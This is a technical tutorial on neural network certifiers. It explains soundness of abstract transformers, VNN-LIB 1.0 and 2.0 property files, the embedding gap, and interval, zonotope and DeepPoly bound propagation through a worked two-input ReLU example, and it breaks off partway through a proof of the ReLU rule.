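# Neural network certification tools: how far their guarantees are proven and how new ones are designed

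## What a neural network certifier claims and what makes the claim sound

A neural network certifier, which many papers call a verifier, is a program that tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given region. A typical requirement is that an image classifier that recognises a car in a photograph should still recognise it after a rotation of less than five degrees. Testing can find failures but can't rule them out, because it runs the network on a finite list of inputs and there are infinitely many such rotations. A certifier analyses the whole region at once, so its verdict, when correct, also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

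Most certifiers that can handle networks of realistic size use abstract interpretation, a method for analysing programs that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The method follows a description of many inputs through a program instead of a single input. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) surveys its use on neural networks and reports that it scales to networks with up to a million neurons, or more than 100 layers. The value of a verdict from such a tool depends on whether the tool is sound, a term with an exact meaning that a very small network can illustrate.

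### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers without loops. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of values from earlier layers, adds a constant, and then usually applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0): it leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one by zero. The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between -1 and 1, and one output, y:

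- h1 = x1 + x2
- h2 = x1 - x2
- y = ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2)

A property of a network combines a condition on the inputs (the precondition, φ) with a condition that the resulting outputs must meet (the postcondition, ψ). The property holds when every input that satisfies φ produces an output that satisfies ψ. This is written f(φ) ⊆ ψ, where f is the network and f(φ) is the set of all outputs it can produce from those inputs. Here the precondition is that x1 and x2 lie in [-1, 1], and the postcondition is that y stays below 2.5.

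The property is true, because y never exceeds 2. Each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, which leaves four cases, and in each case y is a plain linear expression:

| h1 | h2 | y equals | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero or more | zero or more | 2·x1 | 2 |
| zero or more | zero or less | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| zero or less | zero or more | x1 - x2 | 2 |
| zero or less | zero or less | 0 | 0 |

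The network outputs 2 along a whole edge of the input square, because when x1 = 1, y = (1 + x2) + (1 - x2) = 2.

### Proven, counterexample, unknown

Given a network and a property, a certifier reports that the property is proven, returns a counterexample (an allowed input on which the network breaks the property), or answers "unknown". The yearly competition for these tools asks whether any input satisfies the description of a counterexample, so "sat" means that a counterexample exists and "unsat" means that the property is proven.

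The right answer for the property y < 2.5 is "proven". For y < 1.5, it is a counterexample, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where y = 2.

A certifier can return "unknown" for a property that is true. Suppose it bounds each neuron separately and finds that h1 and h2 both lie between -2 and 2. Each ReLU then contributes at most 2, so y is at most 4. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the property because 4 is more than 2.5. Bounding the neurons separately ignores the fact that h1 and h2 share their inputs. Both can equal 2 only if x1 is 2, which the precondition forbids. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *A Tensor-Based Compiler and a Runtime for Neuron-Level DNN Certifier Specifications*, point out that a failed proof can therefore mean either that the property is false or that the analysis is too imprecise to prove it.

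A certifier is sound if it never reports a property as proven when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reports the property as either proven or disproven. Neither quality implies the other. For example, a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but incomplete, and it would have no practical use.

The four-case argument above is both sound and complete, and it extends to any feed-forward ReLU network, but each further ReLU can double the number of cases. One network that Singh and colleagues use to test their compiler has six layers of 500 neurons, which makes roughly 3,000 ReLUs and up to 2^3000 cases. Clever searches skip most of them, but probably no search can be fast on every network. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete even for feed-forward ReLU networks, and for networks in general it is undecidable.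 Singh and colleagues explain in their survey that this is why the leading certifiers are incomplete in general. Their designers give up some precision to save computing time, and accept that a faster certifier will sometimes answer "unknown".

An "unknown" leaves the user no worse off than before. She can give the tool more time, split the input region into smaller pieces, try a more precise certifier or fall back on testing. A false "proven" removes her reason to do any of this, and it looks exactly like a true one. Anyone can quickly detect a false counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such check for a "proven" on its own.

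False proofs also affect any work that relies on the certifier's verdicts. In the development process that Singh and colleagues recommend, engineers deploy a network once it satisfies a large enough share of its properties, and repair it otherwise. Every false proof counts towards that share. Some training methods also use the certifier's bounds to adjust the network's weights, so an unsound bound would influence the training itself.

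### The condition that a sound rule must meet

A certifier based on abstract interpretation works through the network layer by layer. At each point it holds a description of the values that the neurons may take, such as "h1 is between -2 and 2". The kind of description it uses is its abstract domain. For each operation in the network it has a transformer rule, which computes the description of the operation's output from the description of its input. (The papers call this an abstract transformer; it has nothing to do with the transformer architecture behind language models.)

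Write a for a description and γ(a) for the set of all values that fit it. Write f for the operation and f♯ for the rule. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, the paper that introduced a rule checker named ProveSound, define the rule as sound if, for every description a and every set of values c,

c ⊆ γ(a) implies f(c) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)).

If the old description contains a set of values, the new description must contain every result of applying the operation to those values, though it may also contain values that cannot occur.

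*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses a shorter, equivalent condition, f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)). The longer condition implies this one because c can be all of γ(a). Conversely, if c is any subset of γ(a), then f(c) ⊆ f(γ(a)), so the shorter condition implies the longer one.

The certifier starts with a description that contains every allowed input. A sound rule for the first layer turns this into a description that contains every value the layer can produce from those inputs. A sound rule for the second layer does the same for the second layer's values, and so on to the output. The final description therefore contains every output the network can produce from the allowed inputs, so if every output that fits the description is acceptable, all of the network's outputs for those inputs are acceptable. This guarantee holds as long as each rule is sound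 by itself, so nobody has to examine the network as a whole.

For interval descriptions, the ReLU rule turns [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. This rule is sound, and it takes [-2, 2] to [0, 2]. If the rule mistakenly used the lower bound in both places, it would return [max(l, 0), max(l, 0)], which takes [-2, 2] to [0, 0]. The certifier would then compute that both ReLUs, and hence y, are always zero, and report y < 2.5 as proven. That verdict is true, but with the same rule the certifier would also report y < 1.5 as proven, which is false.

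So a certifier with an unsound rule can return correct verdicts for a long time. The faulty rule is even correct on some descriptions, such as any interval that lies wholly below zero, which is why the definition requires the condition to hold for every description. Such a mistake is plausible. In *ConstraintFlow*, the paper that introduced a small language for writing certifiers, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024) tested an automatic check by planting errors of this type in correct rules, swapping a lower bound for an upper one or a plus for a minus, and the check caught them all.

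The condition asks nothing about tightness. A rule that always returned "any number whatever" would meet it.

### Three levels at which soundness can fail

Whether the transformer rules are sound is a mathematical question that people can settle before writing any code. A user, however, relies on a verdict about a network running on a machine, and sound rules alone don't guarantee that this verdict is correct. Errors can enter through the rules, the program that implements them, or the deployed network's arithmetic, which involves a lot of rounding.

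The faulty ReLU rule is a mathematical error, but the program can go wrong even when the rules are right. This is partly because designers state and prove their rules one neuron at a time, while fast code handles whole layers as arrays of numbers. In their compiler paper, Singh and colleagues describe one way this difference can cause errors. Numerical libraries will multiply a list of n numbers by an n-by-n table without raising an error, repeating the list to fill the table. They can repeat it along the rows or along the columns, with different results, and only one of these agrees with the mathematics. In the running example, the wrong choice would turn h1 into 2·x1 and h2 into 0. The maximum of this different network also happens to be 2, so the verdict on y < 2.5 would still be right and the error would go unnoticed.

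Programmers also deliberately depart from the published rules to gain speed. Singh and colleagues cite an implementation of DeepPoly, a widely used analysis that bounds each neuron by linear expressions in other neurons. The implementation stores bounds from earlier layers and reuses them where the original algorithm recomputes them, so the original proof doesn't cover the algorithm the program runs. The change may be harmless, but it has to be checked. ProveSound proved Singh and colleagues' own version of the modified rules sound. The certifier's own rounding is also a program-level issue, since most certifiers compute their bounds with finite precision.

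Even if a certifier's rules and program are correct, its guarantee may not hold for the deployed network. The proof concerns a function on the real numbers, but the device computes in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds as it goes. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples even for 64-bit arithmetic, although allowing for 64-bit rounding did not change which inputs the certifier could certify on its test models. In the running example, the gap between 2 and 2.5 is far larger than any rounding error. A property whose limit is just above the true maximum has no such margin.

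A proof at one level does not carry over to the next. A certifier's code may contain a bug even if a machine has checked every rule the code implements. If someone then verifies the code line by line, rounding errors in the deployed network could still push its output past the certified limit.

### Two criticisms of existing certifiers

ConstraintFlow, by Singh and colleagues, argues that existing platforms "lack formal soundness guarantees" and offer no systematic way to design new certifiers. ProveSound, which they wrote a year later, repeats both complaints almost word for word. The platforms criticized include competitions and benchmark collections as well as libraries, although soundness hardly applies to a competition. The substance of the criticism is in the papers' introductions, which discuss the commonly used libraries auto_LiRPA, ELINA and ERAN.

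Developers usually prove a new certifier's rules sound with pen and paper, which takes an expert in abstract interpretation, and then implement the rules in a general-purpose language. In *ConstraintFlow*, Singh and colleagues describe the result as thousands of lines of "intricate, unverified code".

Existing certifiers do have pen-and-paper proofs, and Singh and colleagues refer to them in the ProveSound paper. These include the proofs for DeepPoly and CROWN, the analyses at the core of ERAN and auto_LiRPA. One of the critics, Gagandeep Singh, is also an author of DeepPoly and ERAN, so the critics know the proofs well. The dispute is over what the proofs cover. They cover the published rules over the real numbers, provided that no human reader has missed a gap, but not the code, the rounding in a deployed network, or later changes to the rules.

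There is also no easy way to extend them to the code. Singh and colleagues judged general program verifiers such as Dafny unsuitable, because the libraries are large and full of constructs such as pointer arithmetic, and because a proof would have to hold for any network a user might supply. They instead write the rules separately and prove them there, which leaves the libraries' code as it was. They tested their checker on unsound rules that they had introduced deliberately, so their case rests on a lack of assurance rather than a record of false verdicts from auto_LiRPA or ERAN.

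Singh and colleagues complain in the compiler paper that users must pick from "a small set of existing, hard-coded certifiers" or make do with testing. Choice matters because, as Gu and colleagues note, many domains allow several sound rules, none of them tighter than all the others, and more precise descriptions tend to take more computation. New activation functions also keep appearing, and each needs a rule.

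How far the charge holds depends on which part of a tool is fixed. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), the auto_LiRPA paper, reports that among early tools, Fast-Lin and the original CROWN code handled only plain feed-forward networks, and DiffAI handled only ReLU activations. The same comparison lists ERAN as supporting general structures and activations, and auto_LiRPA's developers present it as a library for general computational graphs. Users of these two libraries still cannot easily change the analysis.

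To show how much easier the change could be, Singh and colleagues present a version of DeepPoly in 13 lines of ConstraintFlow, compared with thousands of lines of C in the existing implementation. This comparison somewhat overstates the new language's advantage, because ConstraintFlow had no compiler in 2024. The 13 lines were a specification that a machine could check, while the C code could analyse a real network.

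The two complaints are connected by the effort that proofs require. As long as every new rule needs its own proof and few people can write one, a designer who wants to try ten variants needs a separate expert proof for each before she can trust it.

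## Writing down the network and the property

So far the running example has been a few lines of algebra. A certifier reads it as two files, one for the network and one for the property, and its verdict is about the contents of those files. Whether the verdict also applies to the trained network and the requirement its developers had in mind depends on how accurately the files describe them.

### The network file

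Most certifiers read networks in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format for moving trained models between software packages. An ONNX file stores a graph of operations together with the trained weights. For the running example, the graph would contain a multiplication by a two-by-two matrix with entries 1, 1, 1 and -1, then a ReLU, then a sum.

Developers usually train a network in another framework and then convert it to ONNX. Certifiers prove properties of the ONNX version, and most publications assume that the guarantee extends to the original network. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe the conversion as largely manual and say that nobody verifies it.

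ONNX also lacks a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each operation computes. In September 2024, Cordeiro and colleagues found that the documentation described convolution, the central operation of many image networks, in one sentence without a formula. Entries for some other operations refer to the documentation of libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that a working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related uses but had not yet announced a release date. ONNX doesn't fix the order of additions either, and that order can change the result when sums are rounded.

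The person who loads the file makes some of the choices. For example, users of NNV, a certifier from Vanderbilt University, specify the order of the input's dimensions when they import a network by the recommended route, according to the guide *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*. This order indicates, for instance, whether an array holds a plain list of features or an image with channels, height and width.

### The property file describes a counterexample

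Property files use VNN-LIB, a small language whose design Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet*, set out. The annual competition, VNN-COMP, has used it since 2021. Version 1.0 borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula over numbers can be satisfied. The assertions for the running example are:

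```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 2.5))
```

Names beginning with X stand for network inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs, so X_0 and X_1 are x1 and x2, and Y_0 is y. The comparison sign comes first, so (<= X_0 1.0) means X_0 ≤ 1. All five lines must be true at the same time.

The first four lines are the precondition. The last line negates the postcondition, so the property's y < 2.5 becomes y ≥ 2.5 in the file. In general, a property has the form "for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", and the file has the form "there is an x with P(x) and not Q(f(x))". The file therefore describes a counterexample, and "unsat" means that none exists and the property is proven. For the running example, "unsat" is the correct answer.

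VNN-LIB has no way to write "for every", so the user has to negate the property by hand, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the requirement were that y stay strictly between 0.5 and 2.5. The network violates it, since y = 0 when both inputs are zero. A counterexample is an input with y ≤ 0.5 *or* y ≥ 2.5. If the user puts these two conditions on separate assert lines, the certifier combines them with "and". No number is both at most 0.5 and at least 2.5, so the correct answer to this file is "unsat" for every network. The certifier's answer is correct for the file, but the user takes it as proof of a property that is false.

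The same mistake is easy to make with classifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a robustness file has to describe an image for which at least one wrong class beats the right one. If the writer joins the classes with "and", the file describes an image for which all the wrong classes beat the right one at once. Such images are much rarer, so "unsat" becomes much easier to obtain.

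Whoever writes the property also has to know how the surrounding system uses the network's outputs. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They take five measurements and score five possible advisories. One of the original properties requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. In ACAS Xu the *lowest* score determines the advisory, whereas in most image classifiers the highest score determines the class. Someone who assumed that the highest score determined the advisory would write a valid file that specifies the wrong property.

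VNN-LIB files are hard to proofread because they are long. In version 1.0, each variable is a single number, so an image needs separate lines for every pixel. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

### What version 1.0 left out

Version 1.0 had no formally defined syntax and no standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, and Roy and colleagues report that the teams ended up with incompatible variants. The language also had no formal semantics, so no fixed rule determined which mathematical problem a file described, and nobody could prove that a program reading or writing VNN-LIB was correct. The writer of a file also could not state whether the network's numbers should be treated as real numbers or as floating-point numbers of a certain size.

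Version 1.0 also assumed a single run of one network with one input array and one output array. It could not refer to hidden neurons, compare two networks, or compare two runs of the same network.

It is less clear how much arithmetic version 1.0 allowed. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as 1.0. Both are probably right, since a language without a defined syntax permits whatever the available parsers accept. In practice, benchmark designers moved the difficult parts of their properties into the network.

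LinearizeNN, a benchmark by Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The property to check is that the network's output stays close to a simple linear model of the controller. The permitted range therefore depends on the input x, running from A·x + b plus a lower margin to A·x + b plus an upper margin. Because of what they call a VNN-LIB limitation, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak added a skip connection, which carries the input values past the other layers to the outputs. A further linear layer then compares the network's output with the linear model.

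The same trick works on the running example for the property y ≤ x1 + 1, which is true on the whole input square. A skip connection can carry x1 to the end of the network, and one more layer can compute z = y - x1. The property file can then describe a counterexample by z > 1, which is an ordinary condition on an output.

The ml4acopf benchmark, from Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses a network that predicts how to operate an electrical grid. The goal is to bound how far the prediction can violate physical and operating constraints, such as the balance of power at each point of the grid. Some of these constraints involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB can't express, so the designers built the constraint calculations into the network. The first component, made of matrix multiplications and ReLUs, makes the prediction, and the second computes how far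 it violates each constraint. The property file only has to limit the size of the violation.

These workarounds move part of the specification into the ONNX file. A reviewer who reads only the property file of ml4acopf would find a limit on some output but would have to inspect the network to learn what that output measures. An error in the added layers would change the property without changing the property file. The analysed network is also no longer the one engineers would deploy. Roy and colleagues object for this last reason to merging several models into one, which had been the usual way to state properties about more than one network.

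Another benchmark, NN4Sys, replaces the network altogether. The original application, a database index, uses a tree of small networks in which the output of one determines which network runs next. Certifiers could not conveniently handle that selection step, so NN4Sys uses a single larger network trained to do the same job. A proof about the larger network does not carry over to the original tree.

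### VNN-LIB 2.0

Version 2.0 of the standard came out in December 2025, when Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced it to the community. Roy and colleagues, with Daggitt among them, published its theoretical foundations in May 2026. A file now begins with a version number, then declares its networks, and then lists its assertions. After the version line, the running example becomes:

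```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 2.5))
```

The declaration gives each array a type and a shape, so a type checker can reject a reference to X[2], which doesn't exist, or a comparison between numbers of different types. By declaring the type "real", the writer allows the certifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers and accepts that the answer may therefore be wrong for the deployed network. A writer who wants an answer about 32-bit arithmetic declares float32 instead. Many existing certifiers already reason about real numbers, and the type makes that assumption explicit.

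The harder problem was to give VNN-LIB an exact meaning when ONNX has none. Roy and colleagues solve it with what they call a network theory, a list of the things that any model format has to supply: its number types, its arrays, the function that each model computes, and the meaning of comparisons and arithmetic. They define VNN-LIB relative to this list. A query with assertions A, applied to a set of models M, is then satisfiable exactly when

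there is an assignment X of input arrays such that every assertion in A is true,

where the models in M determine the output values from X. When ONNX changes, only the network theory has to change with it. The definition is rigorous, but it is conditional: until someone writes down what ONNX operations compute, a VNN-LIB file has an exact meaning only relative to an assumed meaning of the network file.

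Roy and colleagues also formalised the whole standard in Agda, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language (a proof assistant). This guards against contradictions within the standard and gives later authors a basis for proving certifiers correct, but it does not show that any existing certifier follows the standard.

A property that needs the new version is monotonicity: raising x1 while x2 stays the same never lowers y. It is true of the running example, since both h1 and h2 grow with x1. A counterexample consists of two inputs, so the file has to describe two runs of one network:

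```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

With the bounds on A and C added, the correct answer is "unsat". If x1 and x2 swap roles, the answer becomes "sat", because moving from (0, -1) to (0, 0) raises x2 and lowers y from 1 to 0. A version 1.0 file can express such a property only if someone first builds an ONNX model that contains both runs. The "equal-to" line also lets a certifier reuse bounds from one copy in the other. A similar keyword, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

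Version 2.0 accepts products of variables, so it can express nonlinear conditions, and the LinearizeNN condition no longer needs a skip connection. The only arithmetic operations are still addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the sines and cosines in ml4acopf would still have to be part of the network.

Version 2.0 was adopted quickly. In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track were available in both 1.0 and 2.0. Four of the six in the extended track were available only in 2.0, including one on monotonicity and one on isomorphic networks, both derived from ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of the 2.0 files but fell back on the 1.0 file when they couldn't process a construct, so a good result in the regular track doesn't prove full support for 2.0. The developers of PyRAT, a French certifier, added support for multiple inputs and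 networks, whereas SobolBox, a tool that searches for counterexamples, still accepted only 1.0. The organisers hope to use 2.0 alone in 2027.

### The embedding gap

Both versions of VNN-LIB describe the numbers that enter and leave a network, but requirements usually concern something else, such as a car's position on a road. Ordinary code translates between the two, for example by rescaling measurements before the network receives them. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to link proofs about the network's inputs and outputs to proofs about the system around it.

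Their example is a simulated car on a straight road six metres wide, pushed sideways by a changing wind. A network receives the current and the previous reading of a position sensor and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The requirement is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The proof has three parts:

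- Any controller that meets a certain condition in metres keeps the car on the road.
- Any network that meets a certain condition on vectors gives a controller that meets the condition in metres.
- The trained network meets the condition on vectors.

Daggitt and colleagues proved the part about the road in Agda, and a certifier can prove the part about the trained network. The embedding gap lies in the part between these two.

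When both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, y + 2c - p must lie between -1.25 and 1.25, where c is the current reading in metres, p is the previous one and y is the network's output. The network receives readings rescaled from [-4, 4] to [0, 1], so its inputs are x0 = (c + 4)/8 and x1 = (p + 4)/8. The limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Substituting c = 8·x0 - 4 and p = 8·x1 - 4 turns 2c - p into 16·x0 - 8·x1 - 4. A counterexample is a pair of inputs within those limits for which 16·x0 - 8·x1 + y is at most 2.75 or at least 5.25.

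Scaled limits such as 0.90625 don't look like road positions, so scaling errors are hard to spot. Suppose an engineer scaling the limits by hand forgets to add 4 before dividing by 8, and so writes them as -0.40625 and 0.40625. These correspond to positions from -7.25 metres to -0.75 metres. If negative positions are left of the centre line, an "unsat" result would prove the property only for cars on that side, some of them well off the road. From the centre or the right, the network could still steer off the right-hand edge every time. A second certifier would return the same answer, and even a machine-checked proof of that answer would pass, because both would use the same wrong file.

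An inexact translation can give valid proofs if it includes every input that can occur. Cordeiro and colleagues consider an input that can only be "yes", encoded as 0, or "no", encoded as 1. Listing the allowed values exactly takes a lot of computation when there are many of them, so people commonly allow the whole interval from 0 to 1, including values that can never occur. A proof for the whole interval still covers 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 may not reflect a failure on either of them. A translation that leaves out inputs that can occur, as in the car example, produces unjustified proofs because they don't cover those inputs.

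### One specification for training, certification and proof

Daggitt and colleagues built Vehicle to close the gap. It lets the user write the condition in metres and include the rescaling function in the specification. Unlike ConstraintFlow, which describes certifiers, Vehicle describes properties of networks. Its compiler rewrites the variables in metres in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, then generates queries for a certifier named Marabou. The limits of 0.09375 and 0.90625 above come from the compiler's output, which the user normally never sees. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

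Vehicle generates Agda code from the same specification, so that the result can be used in the larger proof. It also generates a loss function for training, which measures how far a network is from satisfying the property. Without such a tool, developers write the property separately in three languages and check informally that the versions agree. Training with the loss function makes the property more likely to hold but doesn't guarantee it, so certification is still necessary.

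Vehicle also guards against pairing a property with the wrong network, which VNN-LIB permits. A VNN-LIB 2.0 file doesn't name a particular ONNX file; the user pairs them when starting the certifier. Users therefore don't have to rewrite the property each time they export the network again, but they could mistakenly pair it with a different network that has the same shapes. Vehicle stores a hash, a short fingerprint, of the network that Marabou analysed, and the Agda proof fails if the file has changed since.

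Daggitt and colleagues have proven in Agda that Vehicle's translations into certifier queries and loss functions are sound, but they have not proven this for its translation into Agda code. Agda also currently accepts Vehicle's report that the network passed without checking it. Vehicle treats networks as functions on real numbers. It rejects specifications that would need nonlinear constraints, because Marabou accepts only linear ones. CAISAR, a comparable language from France, connects to more certifiers but does not address the embedding gap.

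A compiler can only translate a requirement that someone can state. For the car, the requirement is a short formula, but nobody has a formula for "a picture of a pedestrian" or "a question that means the same". Developers working with images or text usually take known examples and require correct behaviour in a small region around each. In safeNLP, a competition benchmark on classifying sentences, the designers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them to vectors and drew the smallest box around those vectors. A certifier can prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly, including many points that may not correspond to any sentence. But a user can reword a sentence in a way the designers didn't generate, and if its vector falls outside the box, the proof doesn't cover it.

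## Bounding a network's outputs layer by layer

After reading the network and the property, a certifier has to work out which outputs the network can produce. Bound propagation does this by applying a transformer rule to each layer in turn, from the input region to the outputs. In the running example, the true range of y is 0 to 2, and the certifier needs an upper bound below 2.5 to prove the property. How close that bound is to the true maximum depends largely on how much the certifier's descriptions record about relationships between neurons.

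### Intervals

The simplest description gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, set out the rules in a form that suits fast code. For an affine layer, which computes weighted sums plus constants, they write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. With weights W and constants b, the new values are

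μ' = Wμ + b and r' = |W|r,

where |W| is the table of weights with every minus sign removed. For ReLU, or any other function that never decreases, the rule applies the function to both ends of the interval.

In the running example, x1 and x2 have centre 0 and radius 1, so h1 and h2 both get centre 0 and radius 2. This is the interval [-2, 2], which puts y between 0 and 4.

Bounding the outputs takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the bounds are often loose. Gowal and colleagues found that developers can train a network so that the bounds become tight. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and let every pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An exact solver failed to confirm the right answer for 2.23% of the test images, compared with 3.67% for the best earlier method. Training for tight bounds is little help in certifying a network that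 already exists.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of shared inputs. It describes each neuron by an expression

a0 + a1·ε1 + a2·ε2 + ...,

in which every ε, called a noise symbol, is an unknown number between -1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same input contain the same symbol.

The affine rule does the layer's arithmetic on these expressions without losing information. With x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, it gives h1 = ε1 + ε2 and h2 = ε1 - ε2. Unlike the intervals, this description rules out h1 and h2 both being 2.

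ReLU is harder, because its graph has a bend. If h is between l and u, with l below zero and u above, no single expression of this kind captures ReLU(h) exactly. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, enclose the graph in a band between two parallel lines and add a new noise symbol for the position within the band:

ReLU(h) = λh + μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = u/(u - l) and μ = -ul/(2(u - l)).

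They chose this slope because it gives the band with the smallest area. In the running example l = -2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5. Adding the two ReLUs gives

y = ε1 + 1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4,

which lies between -1 and 3. The symbol ε2 has cancelled, which could not happen with intervals. The upper bound has improved from 4 to 3, but the lower bound has got worse, from 0 to -1, because the band includes negative values that ReLU never outputs.

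### Linear bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN bound a neuron's value with two linear expressions in earlier neurons, one from below and one from above. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. The two methods are very similar, but DeepPoly is easier to follow. It also stores an interval for each neuron.

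For an affine layer, both linear bounds are the weighted sum itself, so h1 is at least x1 + x2 and at most x1 + x2. For ReLU, the rule depends on the interval [l, u] of the input h:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output is h.
- If l < 0 < u, then λh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h - l)/(u - l), where λ is any number from 0 to 1.

The upper bound in the last case is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which is the lowest straight line that never falls below ReLU between l and u. For l = -2 and u = 2, the bound is 0.5h + 1.

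DeepPoly keeps only one of the two valid lower bounds, 0 and h. Keeping both would be more precise, but an expression with p positive coefficients would then have up to 2^p lower bounds, since each neuron in it could contribute either one.

### Back-substitution

Linear bounds refer to earlier neurons, so the certifier still has to turn them into numbers. It does this by back-substitution. To find an upper bound for a neuron, the certifier takes these steps:

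1. Start with the neuron's own linear upper bound.
2. Replace each neuron in the expression by its upper bound if its coefficient is positive and by its lower bound if its coefficient is negative.
3. Repeat until only network inputs remain.
4. Replace each input by its largest allowed value if its coefficient is positive and by its smallest if it is negative.

For the running example this gives:

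- y = ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2)
- y ≤ (0.5·h1 + 1) + (0.5·h2 + 1)
- y ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 - x2) + 2 = x1 + 2
- y ≤ 3

An upper bound on a weighted sum of neurons uses a neuron's upper bound if its coefficient is positive and its lower bound if its coefficient is negative, because subtracting a smaller value gives a larger total. For example, an upper bound for ReLU(h1) - ReLU(h2) replaces ReLU(h1) with its upper bound, 0.5·h1 + 1, and ReLU(h2) with its lower bound, 0.

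Step 4 also has a closed form for other input regions. Suppose the inputs lie within distance ε of a point x0, measured in the p-norm. Then, as Zhang and colleagues show, the largest value of a·x + b is

a·x0 + ε‖a‖_q + b, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The input square of the running example is such a region, with x0 = (0, 0), ε = 1 and the maximum norm, for which q = 1. The coefficients of x1 + 2 are 1 and 0, so the formula again gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) still uses DeepPoly's back-substitution with this formula.

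The running example is the first part of the network on which Singh and colleagues demonstrate DeepPoly, and they obtain the same bound of 3. Their full network has two more ReLUs, p = ReLU(y) and q = ReLU(ReLU(h1) - ReLU(h2)), and two class scores, p + q + 1 and q. They want to prove that the first score is always higher. Bounding the scores separately gives [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap. Back-substituting the difference between the scores cancels q and gives [1, 4], which proves the property. It therefore helps to write the property as a single expression before computing any numeric bounds.

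No such trick proves the property y < 2.5. Along the edge where x1 = 1, the two upper lines add up to exactly 1 more than the two ReLUs. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes back-substitution as a greedy, approximate way to solve a linear program, but solving the program exactly would not help here either. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the bounds allow each ReLU to be 1.5, so they cannot give an upper limit on y below 3. The result is "unknown" with both intervals and linear bounds, and the certifier would have to split the problem into cases to settle it.

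### A pen-and-paper proof of the ReLU rule

The ReLU rule is sound if the output always lies between its two linear bounds. The following proof is essentially the one in the DeepPoly paper. It assumes that l ≤ h ≤ u.

**Case 1: u ≤ 0.** Then h ≤ 0, so ReLU(h) = 0, and both bounds are 0.

**Case 2: l ≥ 0.** Then h ≥ 0, so ReLU(h) = h, and both bounds are h.

**Case 3: l < 0 < u.** The value of h may have either sign.

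- *If h < 0*, then ReLU(h) = 0. The lower bound λh is at most 0, because λ is not negative. The upper bound u(h - l)/(u - l) is at least 0, because u and u - l are positive and h - l is not negative.
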